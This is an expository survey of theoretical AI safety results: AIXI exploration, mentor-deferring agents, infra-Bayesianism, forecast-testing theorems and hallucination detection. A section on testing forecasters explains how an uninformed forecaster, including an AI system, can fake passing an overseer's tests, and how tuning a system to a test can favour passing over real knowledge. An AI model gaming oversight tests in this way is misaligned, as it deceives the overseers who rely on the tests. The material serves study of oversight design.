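Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI may never explore. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, a small number ε and any computable policy, such as "always press the left button". They then add an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from it, an outcome they call "hell". The new mixture gives weight 1/2 to this environment and weight ε/2 to ξ.

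This mixture still gives positive weight to every environment that ξ contains. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the environment with the threat keeps about 99% of the weight. Any other action is worth 0 there and at most 1 under ξ, so its overall value is less than 0.01. The agent therefore keeps pressing the left button as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time.

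The same change of prior would hardly affect a pure predictor. Since ξ has weight 0.005 in the new mixture, the predictor would lose at most 7.6 bits more than with ξ alone. But in a prediction task that rewards AIXI for each correct bit, a prior of this kind can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Leike and Hutter would like to reject such priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior, and they report that one serious attempt at a definition failed. Rejecting these priors would not be enough, because the agent with two buttons had a fairly ordinary prior and still gave up too early in some environments.

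Pareto optimality doesn't single out AIXI either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever two policies first differ, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after one choice and 0 forever after the other. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of prior.

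### Why thorough exploration leads to ruin

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent regularly samples an environment according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and proves that an agent with a bounded planning horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the agent's value approaches the best value still attainable from its current situation. An agent at the bottom of a cliff, where its actions make no difference, therefore counts as optimal.

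Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent with this guarantee must try everything. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 the agent carries out every computable plan of a fixed length available in it infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the agent did so only five times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experience in this environment, so it would never make a sixth attempt there and would fall short of the best attainable value at every later opportunity. That contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable environment.

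The proof assumes that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, because an agent that already received nearly the maximum reward would have no reason to look for more reward. Cohen and colleagues add that all existing agents with such guarantees try everything even without this assumption.

Suppose one of these plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts and zero probability of surviving if it keeps trying forever. It can escape destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because in the real world an agent that can't destroy itself must have lost many of its abilities. They prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

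One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he could never settle the question without jumping. The theorem doesn't fix when an agent must take a risk like this, so an agent with the guarantee may be safe for a very long time. But an overseer who asks for eventual optimality in every computable environment is also asking the agent to take such a risk eventually.

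Much reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false. Their agent, Mentee, gives up the guarantee of optimality and explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

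### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this approach further. Its agent maximises expected reward under a universal mixture, as AIXI does, but sometimes hands control to one of several mentors. A mentor could be a person or an AI system that people already trust. The mentor needs to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

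The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent learns from experience to expect rewards near 1, so it has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 forever brings the expected value down to −1, however good the other outcomes are. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the highest value the agent can expect is −1 or below.

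Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from their actions. At step t, if no mentor is already in charge, a mentor period starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. For γ = 0.99, the schedule is as follows.

| Step | Probability that a period starts | Length of a period | Share of steps in mentor periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 115 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 230 | 70% |
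| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 345 | 26% |

Around step 1,000,000, the agent acts for itself for 99 steps on average, and then a mentor acts for 230. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the mentors' share of steps goes to zero, but it falls slowly. After a billion steps, mentors would still act about a quarter of the time.

The capability theorem assumes that the true environment is in the mixture and that its rewards are never negative. It compares the agent's value at each step with the value of letting a mentor take over from there, leaving out mentors that the agent almost never selects. For any fixed margin, the share of steps on which the agent does worse than the best mentor by more than that margin goes to zero. The expected number of such steps in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

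Low values also trigger the mentor at most L ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) times on average. For L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^−20, this bound is about 1.4 million steps.

The theorem's constants are so large that, with these numbers and a single mentor, its bound on the agent's total squared shortfall exceeds the number of steps until after step 10^23. The shortfall can never exceed 1 per step, so the bound adds nothing until then. The theorem therefore gives an overseer no useful deadline, though the agent may do much better in practice.

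### Simple unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognise in the record of actions, observations and rewards. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that always decides whether the event has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for some constant C, if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

then the part of the agent that maximises reward never triggers the event until a mentor has done so. If the mentors would never cause a certain simple catastrophe, the agent's own actions won't cause it either.

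The proof uses an imagined hell like the one in Leike and Hutter's construction. The prior includes environments that fit all the data so far but give a reward of −L forever once the event has happened, so no experience before the event can count against them. If the event has a short description, a short program can describe this change in rewards, and these environments therefore have a probability of at least about 2^−(K + C) at the moment of the event. L is large enough that these environments lower the value of any action that triggers the event to −1 or below. The agent therefore chooses another action, or defers to a mentor if every action has a value that low.

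The theorem covers all sufficiently simple events, so nobody has to list them in advance. "The agent has issued a command to delete the backups" would count if a short program could recognise such commands. The theorem does not cover harm that leaves no trace in the record or harm that only a long program could recognise. If an observation rather than an action completes the event, the agent hands over to a mentor immediately afterwards, which may be too late.

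The protection also weakens once the event has happened. If L is 1,000 times larger than the theorem requires, the agent's own policy can trigger the event only after it has happened at least 36 times.

Every extra bit in an event's description doubles the L needed to cover it, and a larger L also makes the agent more cautious about harmless new events. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good new events from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve things that no mentor could. It might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The agent isn't computable, so any real version would have to be an approximation.

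The safety proof relies on the breadth of the prior and doesn't need the true environment to be in the mixture, but its guarantee is only as useful as the mentors are safe. The capability theorem does need the true environment to be in the mixture (realizability). That assumption may fail in a world that contains other uncomputable agents of the same kind, which is the grain-of-truth problem again.

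### What approximation does to the guarantees

Suwandi studies agents that plan with a trained predictor instead of the ideal mixture. The predictor trains on fixed-length episodes in which a training policy chooses the actions. The training gap η is again the predictor's expected extra loss compared with the mixture, now per episode. The coverage factor κ is the largest ratio, over all histories and actions, of how often the deployed policy reaches them to how often the training policy does. If the deployed agent always opens with an action that the training policy opens with 1% of the time, κ is at least 100.

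In an environment of complexity K, the predictor's total squared error is at most of order K + κ·η·2^K. Li and Teng's bound for passive prediction has the same form without κ. For K = 20 and η = 0.001, the second term is about 1,050 if κ is 1 and about 105,000 if κ is 100. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments produce extra errors of order κ·η·2^K, even when the predictor is computable.

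The two penalties multiply when the agent has taken a rare action and the history has also revealed that the agent is in a rare environment. If all environments look the same until after the last prediction that counts, only κ matters, however rare the true environment is.

Planning can lead the agent straight to the predictor's errors. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent chooses a string of binary actions and then wins or loses. Suppose the string has 20 actions, and every string wins half the time except twenty 0s, which wins only a quarter of the time. The predictor is right about every other string but gives twenty 0s a three-quarters chance of winning. Random training reaches this string about once in a million episodes, so the training gap is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner still chooses this string, because it has the highest predicted chance of winning.

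Suwandi then considers whether an approximate agent would defer to a mentor when the ideal one would. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most

δ + √(0.35·c·η),

where δ is the probability of entering a situation whose coverage ratio exceeds c. Call the largest such error b, over all the policies that the agent considers. When rewards can go down to −L, the error can be L + 1 times as large. The approximate and ideal agents are then sure to make the same decision only if the ideal value is more than (L + 1)b from the threshold, plus any error in the planning itself.

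With η = 0.001, c = 100 and δ = 0, b is about 0.19. For L = 1,000, the required distance is then about 186. But no value can exceed 1, which is only 2 above the threshold of −1, so the guarantee never covers a decision to carry on without a mentor. Suwandi also gives a cautious rule under which the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. The rule raises the threshold by (L + 1)b, which in this example would make the agent defer every time. The agent could avoid this only if b were below about 0.002, which would require a training gap roughly 9,000 times smaller.

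These figures apply to a decision at the start of an episode. The guarantee is even weaker after an unusual history. If a history occurs in one of 1,000 training episodes, the gap from that point on can be 1,000 times the average, and Suwandi shows that this factor is unavoidable. This matters because the moments when a mentor is most needed are likely to be rare in training.

Even if the two agents always agreed about when to defer, they would not be equally safe. Suppose there are two actions and two equally likely environments, and each environment gives a reward of 1 for a different action and 0 for the other. The ideal agent is indifferent and takes the first action by convention, while an approximation that slightly overrates the second action takes the second. Neither agent expects a value low enough to defer, but in the environment that rewards the first action, the ideal agent always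 succeeds and the approximate one always fails. Suwandi notes that this doesn't refute the theorems about Golden Handcuffs, which concern the ideal agent, but a working version would need a separate guarantee for the actions it takes between handovers.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Another line of work starts from the failure of realizability. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, Vanessa Kosoy explained that an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. The agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself. Its hypotheses therefore don't include a world that contains the agent or others as powerful.

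If none of a learner's hypotheses is true, its forecasts can stay bad indefinitely. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of Laplace's rule on one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The rule's forecasts never settle down, and at the end of each long run it gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that just occurred, right before an even longer run of the other.

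One reader objects in the comments that learning a rule doesn't always require computing it. Suppose the label of a network is either the size of its largest group of points that are all linked to each other, or the size of its largest group with no links between them. Both numbers are hard to compute in general, but if the learner can ask about a network in which every point is linked to every other, it can tell from one answer which rule is in use. The reply is that such cases are rare, and that nobody could in practice specify a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and includes an exact description of the universe. The objection shows that Kosoy's argument about computation isn't a general proof, but the reply seems right about the physical world.

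Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. For example, "every other bit is a 0" leaves the remaining bits open. Formally, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions (one that contains every weighted average of its members), also called a credal set. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set, as if an opponent called Murphy chose the distribution.

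*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. A powerful predictor called Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer doesn't influence the truth, expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega can ask a question he gets wrong unless he would get both right, which happens only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question and declines because the worst case is a loss.

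*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) turns this into a theory of learning. In each round the agent chooses an action, and nature chooses any distribution of results that the true hypothesis allows for that action. Nature's choice can depend on the whole history. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret is the highest expected total reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis, minus the expected total reward it gets. For many classes of hypotheses, some learner has regret that grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

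For example, suppose a taxi always gives a reward of 0.6, while a bus gives anything from 0.3 to 0.9. An agent that learns only this is guaranteed about 0.6 per round in the long run. If the bus always gives 0.9, the agent may keep taking the taxi and still have no regret. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and the guarantee applies to every true hypothesis in the class. So if the class also contains "the bus gives at least 0.8", the guarantee rises to about 0.8. Infra-Bayesianism therefore still needs a true hypothesis in the class, but that hypothesis can leave much of the world undescribed.

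The algorithms also require a lot of computation, and Appel and Kosoy's is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case with an efficient learner. Actions and results are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations between the action and the average result. The learner's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, which is close to the best possible. It doesn't have to discover all the equations, because possibilities that nature never uses don't add to its regret. But Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe.

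These guarantees don't cover permanent traps. In the basic game, the results that nature may choose depend only on the current action, so one bad choice can't lower what the agent can guarantee itself later. Appel and Kosoy also treat longer tasks, but divide them into episodes that each start afresh. If a single mistake could destroy an agent, the agent would still need other protection, such as a mentor.

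## Testing a forecaster who may know nothing

Suppose an overseer must decide from a record of forecasts whether the forecaster knows anything about the process behind the data. The overseer chooses a test in advance, the forecaster gives a probability in each round, and the test eventually passes or fails the forecaster. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities should almost always pass. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test by randomizing. The same is true of every test that has a deadline and almost never fails an informed forecaster.

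An ignorant forecaster can easily pass some tests. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes one that compares the average forecast with the share of 1s. To pass it, the forecaster starts with one half, then says 1 if the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of 1s, and 0 if they add up to more. The two totals always differ by exactly one half, so after 1,000 rounds the average forecast and the share of 1s differ by only 0.0005. On the sequence 101010…, this forecaster passes despite being certain and wrong in every round after the first.

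In another example, from Pomatto's *Testable forecasts* (2021), a forecaster passes if their forecasts gave the data a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten rounds. The forecaster picks one of the 1,024 possible strings at random, gives it probability zero, and gives each of the others probability 1/1,023. They beat the benchmark unless the chosen string occurs, so they pass with probability 1,023/1,024.

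### The argument as a game

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved the general result. It rests on four premises:

- The test gives its verdict after a fixed number of rounds.
- Whatever the true process is, a forecaster who announces its probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The forecaster knows the test and may randomize.
- Nothing limits the forecaster's computing power.

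We can treat the test as a game in which Nature picks a sequence, the forecaster picks a complete set of forecasts, and the forecaster wins by passing. Suppose Nature announces its strategy first. A strategy that picks a sequence at random is a probability measure over sequences, so the forecaster can announce the same measure. The forecaster is then informed and wins with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who announces a strategy first, so the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that wins with probability of about 1 − ε against every sequence. Forecasts can take infinitely many values, so Sandroni uses a more general minimax theorem by Ky Fan.

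This argument has the same structure as the short minimax proof for calibration, but it also applies to tests of other properties. It assumes only that informed forecasters are guaranteed some probability of passing. If that probability is 99%, an ignorant forecaster can also pass about 99% of the time.

A test of accuracy can fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Suppose the tester requires a total log loss below 10 bits over 20 rounds. No forecaster can pass on every sequence, because the probabilities of all 1,048,576 binary strings add up to 1, so fewer than 1,024 of them can have a probability above 2^−10. But a forecaster who knows that the data are fair coin tosses, and predicts accordingly, loses 20 bits and always fails. A low loss shows that the forecaster could predict these data, but a high loss may only mean that the data are noisy.

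Heavier penalties don't separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider a contract that pays the forecaster and fines them if they fail the test. Suppose the payment is worth 1 and the fine costs 10. An informed forecaster who fails 1% of the time expects to gain 0.9. An ignorant one who uses the randomized strategy also expects about 0.9, whatever the data turn out to be, so a fine large enough to deter the ignorant forecaster also deters the informed one. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* that testing can separate experts from non-experts if the experts can acquire further information.

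### Tests without a deadline

Olszewski and Sandroni do not assume a fixed deadline. Their tester may watch forever and reject at any time, as long as each rejection depends only on the data and forecasts for rounds up to that point. An ignorant forecaster can still pass with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε.

The proof in *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) shows why. For each n, some strategy that uses only a finite set of forecasts is good enough for the first n rounds. These strategies form a tree in which each one leads to its extensions by one more round. The tree is infinite, but each strategy has only finitely many such extensions, so the tree contains an infinite branch. That branch is a strategy that is good enough at every stage.

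*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) considers tests whose verdict can depend on the whole infinite record but which use only the forecasts made along the path that actually occurs. Shmaya replaces the minimax theorem with a theorem by Donald Martin about infinite games, and proves that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test that is a Borel function, which covers practically every test anyone could write down. He also uses the axiom of choice to construct a non-Borel test that nobody can fake.

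He finds another exception when the forecasts are about the infinite future. In each round, the forecaster gives the probability that the sequence contains infinitely many 1s, and passes if these probabilities converge to 1 when there are infinitely many and to 0 when there aren't. An informed forecaster passes with probability 1. But for every randomized strategy an ignorant forecaster might use, there is a sequence on which that strategy passes with probability at most one half. No overseer could use this test, because no one can tell from a finite record whether the 1s will stop.

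### Asking about paths that did not occur

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that nobody can pass by faking knowledge, whatever the true process is. The forecaster must submit a complete theory before the data arrive, with a probability for the next bit after every possible history.

The tester starts with a fixed list of sequences chosen so that every finite string begins at least one of them, such as the list of all sequences that are all 0s from some point on. For each whole number k and each sequence on the list, say number i, the tester looks for a round late enough that the theory gives a probability of at most 2^−(k+i) to data that match the sequence until that round and depart from it later. The test rejects the theory if the data are not on the list and, for every k, they match some listed sequence until the round for that k and that sequence.

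If the theory is a fair coin and k is 10, the data have to match the first sequence for 11 rounds, or the second for 12, or the third for 13, and so on. The probabilities of these matches add up to at most 2^−10. The test rejects the theory only if such a match occurs for every k, so it rejects a true theory with probability zero.

An ignorant forecaster can draw a theory at random, and how late a round is needed depends on the theory. But for each listed sequence, some round is late enough for almost all the theories the forecaster might draw. Nature can follow one listed sequence past such a round, switch to another for even longer, and continue like this forever. The test then rejects the forecaster's theory with probability 1. This happens on a co-meagre set of sequences.

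The test requires the theory's predictions for the listed sequences, most of which never occur. A forecaster who gives only one probability a day doesn't provide these predictions.

One version of the test rejects after finitely many rounds, if the tester accepts a small risk of rejecting the truth. But it cannot also announce every pass in finite time, because Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an ignorant forecaster can fake any test that does, even one that uses the forecaster's whole theory. An overseer who uses the version that rejects in finite time may therefore wait forever for a pass.

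They also don't show that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. For any finite list of processes, a forecaster can choose a theory at random in a way that makes it almost certain to pass if the data come from a process on the list. As with Belot's results, a co-meagre set of failures may have probability zero under every process that an overseer takes seriously.

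### Assuming more about the data

A tester who knows something about the process can relax the requirement that every informed forecaster pass. For example, if everyone agrees that the data are tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, the tester can demand that the forecaster name the bias and repeat it every day.

This blocks the minimax argument. If Nature draws the bias at random, the forecaster's best reply is to average over the possible biases, and this average changes as data come in. When all biases are equally likely, the average is Laplace's rule, which the tester no longer allows.

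Pomatto proves that this pattern is general. A class of processes is testable if and only if some weighted average of its members differs from every member almost as much as two probability measures can differ. The tester can then use that average as a benchmark and pass a forecaster who gives the data a higher probability than the benchmark does.

Suppose the benchmark is Laplace's rule and 700 of 1,000 tosses are heads. A forecaster who named a bias of 0.7 beats the benchmark by about 4.8 bits, while one who named 0.6 loses to it by about 26 bits. Only biases between about 0.66 and 0.74 beat it, so someone who picked a bias uniformly at random had about a 7% chance of passing. This range narrows with more data.

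Markov processes, in which the next outcome depends only on the current one, are also testable. But a class is not testable if it contains a reference model and consists of processes on which that model's total expected log loss exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed number of bits. Pomatto also warns that if the tester chooses the wrong class, informed forecasters outside it fail immediately. Olszewski and Sandroni object that in a narrow class the tester could learn the process without an expert, in the case of coin tosses by counting heads. They are right, but an expert can state the coin's bias before the first toss.

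This solution already fails for the next larger class, the exchangeable processes. A process is exchangeable if the probability of a string depends only on how many 0s and 1s it contains, not on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable process is equivalent to drawing a coin's bias from some prior and then tossing that coin forever. Averages of exchangeable processes are also exchangeable, so the tester has to allow Laplace's rule again. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) confirms that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test on this class that has a deadline.

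With an infinite record, however, they construct a test that nobody can fake, using only the forecasts made along the actual path. The tester multiplies the forecasts for the bits that occurred to get the theory's probability for each opening string. With each additional bit, the tester can calculate one more moment of the prior (the average of the bias, of its square, of its cube and so on), and all the moments together determine the prior. The long-run frequency of 1s gives the coin's bias. The tester can then use Olszewski and Sandroni's method to check whether someone with this prior should have expected this bias.

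Neither assumption is enough on its own. If the data are infinite but could come from any process, Shmaya's theorem applies. If the process is exchangeable but the data are finite, a tester can estimate the bias as accurately as they like and still be unable to tell an expert from a fake.

### Comparing forecasters

An overseer who dismisses the only forecaster has to fall back on their own beliefs, which may be worse. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) give this as one reason to rank forecasters instead of passing or failing each one. If two forecasters assigned probabilities a and b to the data so far, the first scores a/(a + b) and the second scores b/(a + b).

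In one example, a fair coin determines whether it rains. One forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain, and the other always gives 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the first forecaster's score is 0.993, although both are wrong about the chance of rain.

The ranking protects an informed forecaster. If one of the two knows the true probabilities, that forecaster's score settles below 0.01 with probability at most 1/99, whatever the other does. An ignorant rival can still do well by keeping their forecasts close to the informed one's. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) cites a result by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that if one forecaster is informed, either a likelihood test identifies them or the other's forecasts are close to theirs.

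Another method, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration, tests two forecasters together by grouping the days according to both their forecasts. For example, the tester checks how often it rained on the days when one forecaster said 70% and the other said 40%. An informed forecaster always passes. If one of the two is informed, an ignorant rival has no chance of passing except on a topologically small set of processes.

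These guarantees require at least one informed forecaster, and the overseer may be unable to check this. Even when one forecaster is correct, no test always ranks it higher, because two different processes may never produce enough evidence to tell them apart. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that such a test exists for a class of processes only if an infinite record would distinguish every pair in the class with certainty.

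### The cost of faking

Sandroni's theorem proves that a faking strategy exists, but not that anyone can find it. If the test has a deadline, a program can search a finite set of strategies, but the set may be extremely large. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows that a tester can exploit this difficulty.

The first test uses the diagonal sequence of the forecaster's program. It fails a forecaster only if the data match this sequence for n rounds and the forecaster had given that string a probability below ε. An informed forecaster gives the string its true probability, so it fails with probability less than ε. A forecaster using the program gives the string a probability of at most 2^−n, so it fails if the string occurs and 2^−n is below ε. One test can cover all programs within a given time limit by diagonalizing against each in turn, but it needs somewhat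 more time than they do.

Another of their tests takes little computation to run. The data encode a number followed by a list of factors, such as 15 followed by 5 and 3. The forecaster fails if the list is the correct prime factorization and they gave it a probability below ε after seeing the number. An informed forecaster again fails with probability less than ε. But a forecaster who can pass on every sequence must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least ε. If ε is 0.01, drawing 300 lists at random from their forecasts would produce the correct one about 95% of the time, and multiplication would confirm it. Faking this test is therefore at least as hard as factoring, and Fortnow and Vohra thought a fast factoring method was unlikely to exist. They also describe a test that is even harder to fake, because the forecaster would have to solve every problem that a computer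 can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

Hu and Shmaya remove the time limit by constructing a computable test, without a deadline, that no program can fake, however long it runs. The test combines a diagonal test for every program and allows each one half the error probability of the one before, so that the total stays below ε. Programs that never answer cause no difficulty, because the test for a program only takes effect once the tester has finished calculating that program's diagonal sequence. This one test defeats every faking program, each on some computable process of its own, even though no single computable sequence defeats every predictor. A forecaster with a halting oracle could fake any computable test, since it could use the oracle to find the infinite branch in the tree of strategies.

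These tests expose an ignorant forecaster only if Nature produces one of the special strings. On ordinary weather data, such a forecaster would almost certainly pass every test. Hu and Shmaya note that for every calibration test, the more familiar kind, there is a faking strategy that runs in polynomial time.

### AI systems as forecasters

If a test has a deadline and would pass anyone who knew the true probabilities, the theorems imply that passing it doesn't by itself rule out ignorance. The overseer needs some other reason to believe that the AI system knows the process, such as a narrower class of possible processes or a rival known to be informed. The theorems don't imply that a system that passes is ignorant, or that training would produce a strategy for faking knowledge.

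A forecaster can easily come to know the test without anyone intending to deceive. If a developer keeps adjusting a system until it scores well on a particular test, the adjustments can favour whatever passes, whether or not it reflects knowledge. Choosing the test at random is not enough to prevent this, because Olszewski and Sandroni show that a forecaster who knows the odds of each test being chosen can still pass. But they also prove that no strategy can pass all tests of the kind they study at once, so it helps to keep both the test and those odds secret until the system can no longer be changed.

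Unlike someone testing a human expert, an overseer with a copy of the system can run it on histories that never occurred and record its forecasts. The 2009 test requires these forecasts, but the overseer still couldn't carry out that test exactly, because its rounds depend on the probability that the theory gives to an entire infinite sequence, and no finite number of queries reveals that probability.

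How much it matters that an uninformed forecaster can pass a test depends on what the overseer wants the forecasts for. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that most of this literature doesn't specify how a tester benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. A shop that uses forecasts to order stock may need only calibration, however the forecaster achieved it. But if the overseer will use the system for a decision unlike any in the record, the past score is useful only insofar as it reflects knowledge of the process being forecast.

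## Detecting errors from examples and finite evaluations

An overseer of a language model may want to know whether the model's statements are true. Researchers call fluent but false output a hallucination. Models produce too much text for people to check it all, so a program that could detect hallucinations would be valuable. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies when such a program can exist.

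### A detector that sees only true statements

The setup extends Gold's game. Each language in a known, countable collection contains exactly the statements that are true in one possible world. An adversary picks the true language from this collection and lists its members one at a time. The adversary also picks any set of statements as the model's possible outputs. In each round, the detector sees one more true statement and may ask finitely many questions about whether a given statement belongs to a given language or to the model's outputs. It then gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, meaning that at least one of its possible outputs is false. The detector gets no feedback on its verdicts, and it succeeds if they are all correct from some round on.

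Karbasi and colleagues prove that a collection of languages has a detector if and only if some learner can identify every language in it. This requires each language to have a telltale.

A learner that can identify the language is easy to turn into a detector. In round t, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks the first t statements on a fixed list of all statements. If the model can output one that isn't in the guessed language, the detector reports a hallucination. Suppose the collection consists of the multiples of each whole number, the true statements are the multiples of 6, and the model outputs exactly those. If the adversary keeps listing 12, the learner guesses the multiples of 12. In round six, the detector finds that the model can output 6 and wrongly reports a hallucination. Once 18 appears, the learner guesses the multiples of 6 and the detector permanently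 withdraws the report. If the model could also output 1,000,001, which is not a multiple of 6, the detector would after that report no hallucination until round 1,000,001.

The converse is more surprising, because a detector only has to answer yes or no, while a learner has to name a language. In round t, the learner takes the first t languages in the collection and discards any that lack one of the examples seen so far. It runs a copy of the detector on each remaining language, as if that language were the model's set of outputs, and names the first one the detector clears. The examples eventually rule out every language that comes before the true one in the collection and lacks a true statement. If an earlier language contains all the true statements and some false ones, the examples never rule it out, but the detector eventually reports hallucination. The detector also eventually clears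 the true language, so the learner settles on it.

Gold's class of all finite languages and one infinite language therefore has no detector. Suppose the model can output every string in the infinite language, and the adversary adds a new string to the examples only after the detector reports a hallucination. If the reports eventually stop, the true language is finite, and the detector misses the model's outputs that fall outside it. If the reports never stop, the adversary lists the whole infinite language, so the model never hallucinates and the detector is wrong infinitely often.

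Producing true statements can therefore be easier than checking whether a model does so, since generation in the limit is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. A generator can keep to statements that are true in many possible worlds, but a detector has to judge whatever the model outputs. Consider the earlier collection, which contains the set of all integers and, for each i, the integers from −i upwards. If a model outputs only positive integers, a detector can immediately conclude that it makes no errors. If a model outputs all integers, no detector can judge it correctly in every case. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every model, but an overseer may still be able to check a model with a narrow range of outputs.

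The definition is also very strict, since one false statement among infinitely many counts as hallucinating. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying the weaker task of detecting whether the density of false outputs exceeds some threshold.

### What labels add

Detection becomes possible if experts label the examples. In this version of the game, the adversary lists every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model can output. If the model never hallucinates, no such statement exists and the detector is right from the start. Otherwise, one of the model's false statements appears on the list after finitely many rounds, and the detector is right from then on.

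This works for every countable collection, and the detector doesn't need to be given the collection. Karbasi and colleagues see it as theoretical support for training methods in which people mark a model's bad answers. The support is limited because the theorem requires labels that are always correct and eventually cover every statement. If experts label 1,000 statements a day and the model's only false one is the ten-millionth on the list, the detector needs about 27 years to find it.

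### Harmful statements

Some outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon, are unacceptable even if they are true or fluent. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this with two unknown languages, one permitted and one harmful, which may overlap. The adversary lists the members of both and labels each string by the language it comes from. A string in both languages eventually appears with both labels. The safe strings are those in the permitted language but not in the harmful one.

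Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that a learner given harmful examples may still be unable to identify the safe language, even though false statements help in hallucination detection. In their proof, all integers are permitted. The harmful language contains 0, the positive even numbers and either all the negative numbers or only those down to some limit. The adversary begins as if no negative number were harmful. When the learner names the matching safe language, the adversary labels −1 as harmful. When the learner corrects its guess, the adversary labels −2 as harmful, and so on. If the learner corrects its guess every time, every negative number ends up labelled harmful, and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often.

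A string labelled harmful stays harmful, but no label certifies that a string is safe, because the adversary can later list a permitted string as harmful. Hallucination detection with labels differs in that a statement labelled true stays true.

A generator has to produce new safe strings but doesn't have to identify the safe language. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that safe generation is still at least as hard as identification in general. An algorithm that could generate safely from every pair of collections could be used to identify the languages in any collection, which Gold's theorem rules out. The result holds even if the algorithm may output anything when there are only finitely many safe strings.

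A small example shows how safe generation can fail. For each n, the permitted language may contain all negative integers and the numbers from 1 to n, while the harmful one contains −1 to −n. The collections also include the limiting case, in which all integers except 0 are permitted and all negative ones are harmful. (To make every harmful language infinite, as the definition requires, we can add the same infinite set of other strings to each.)

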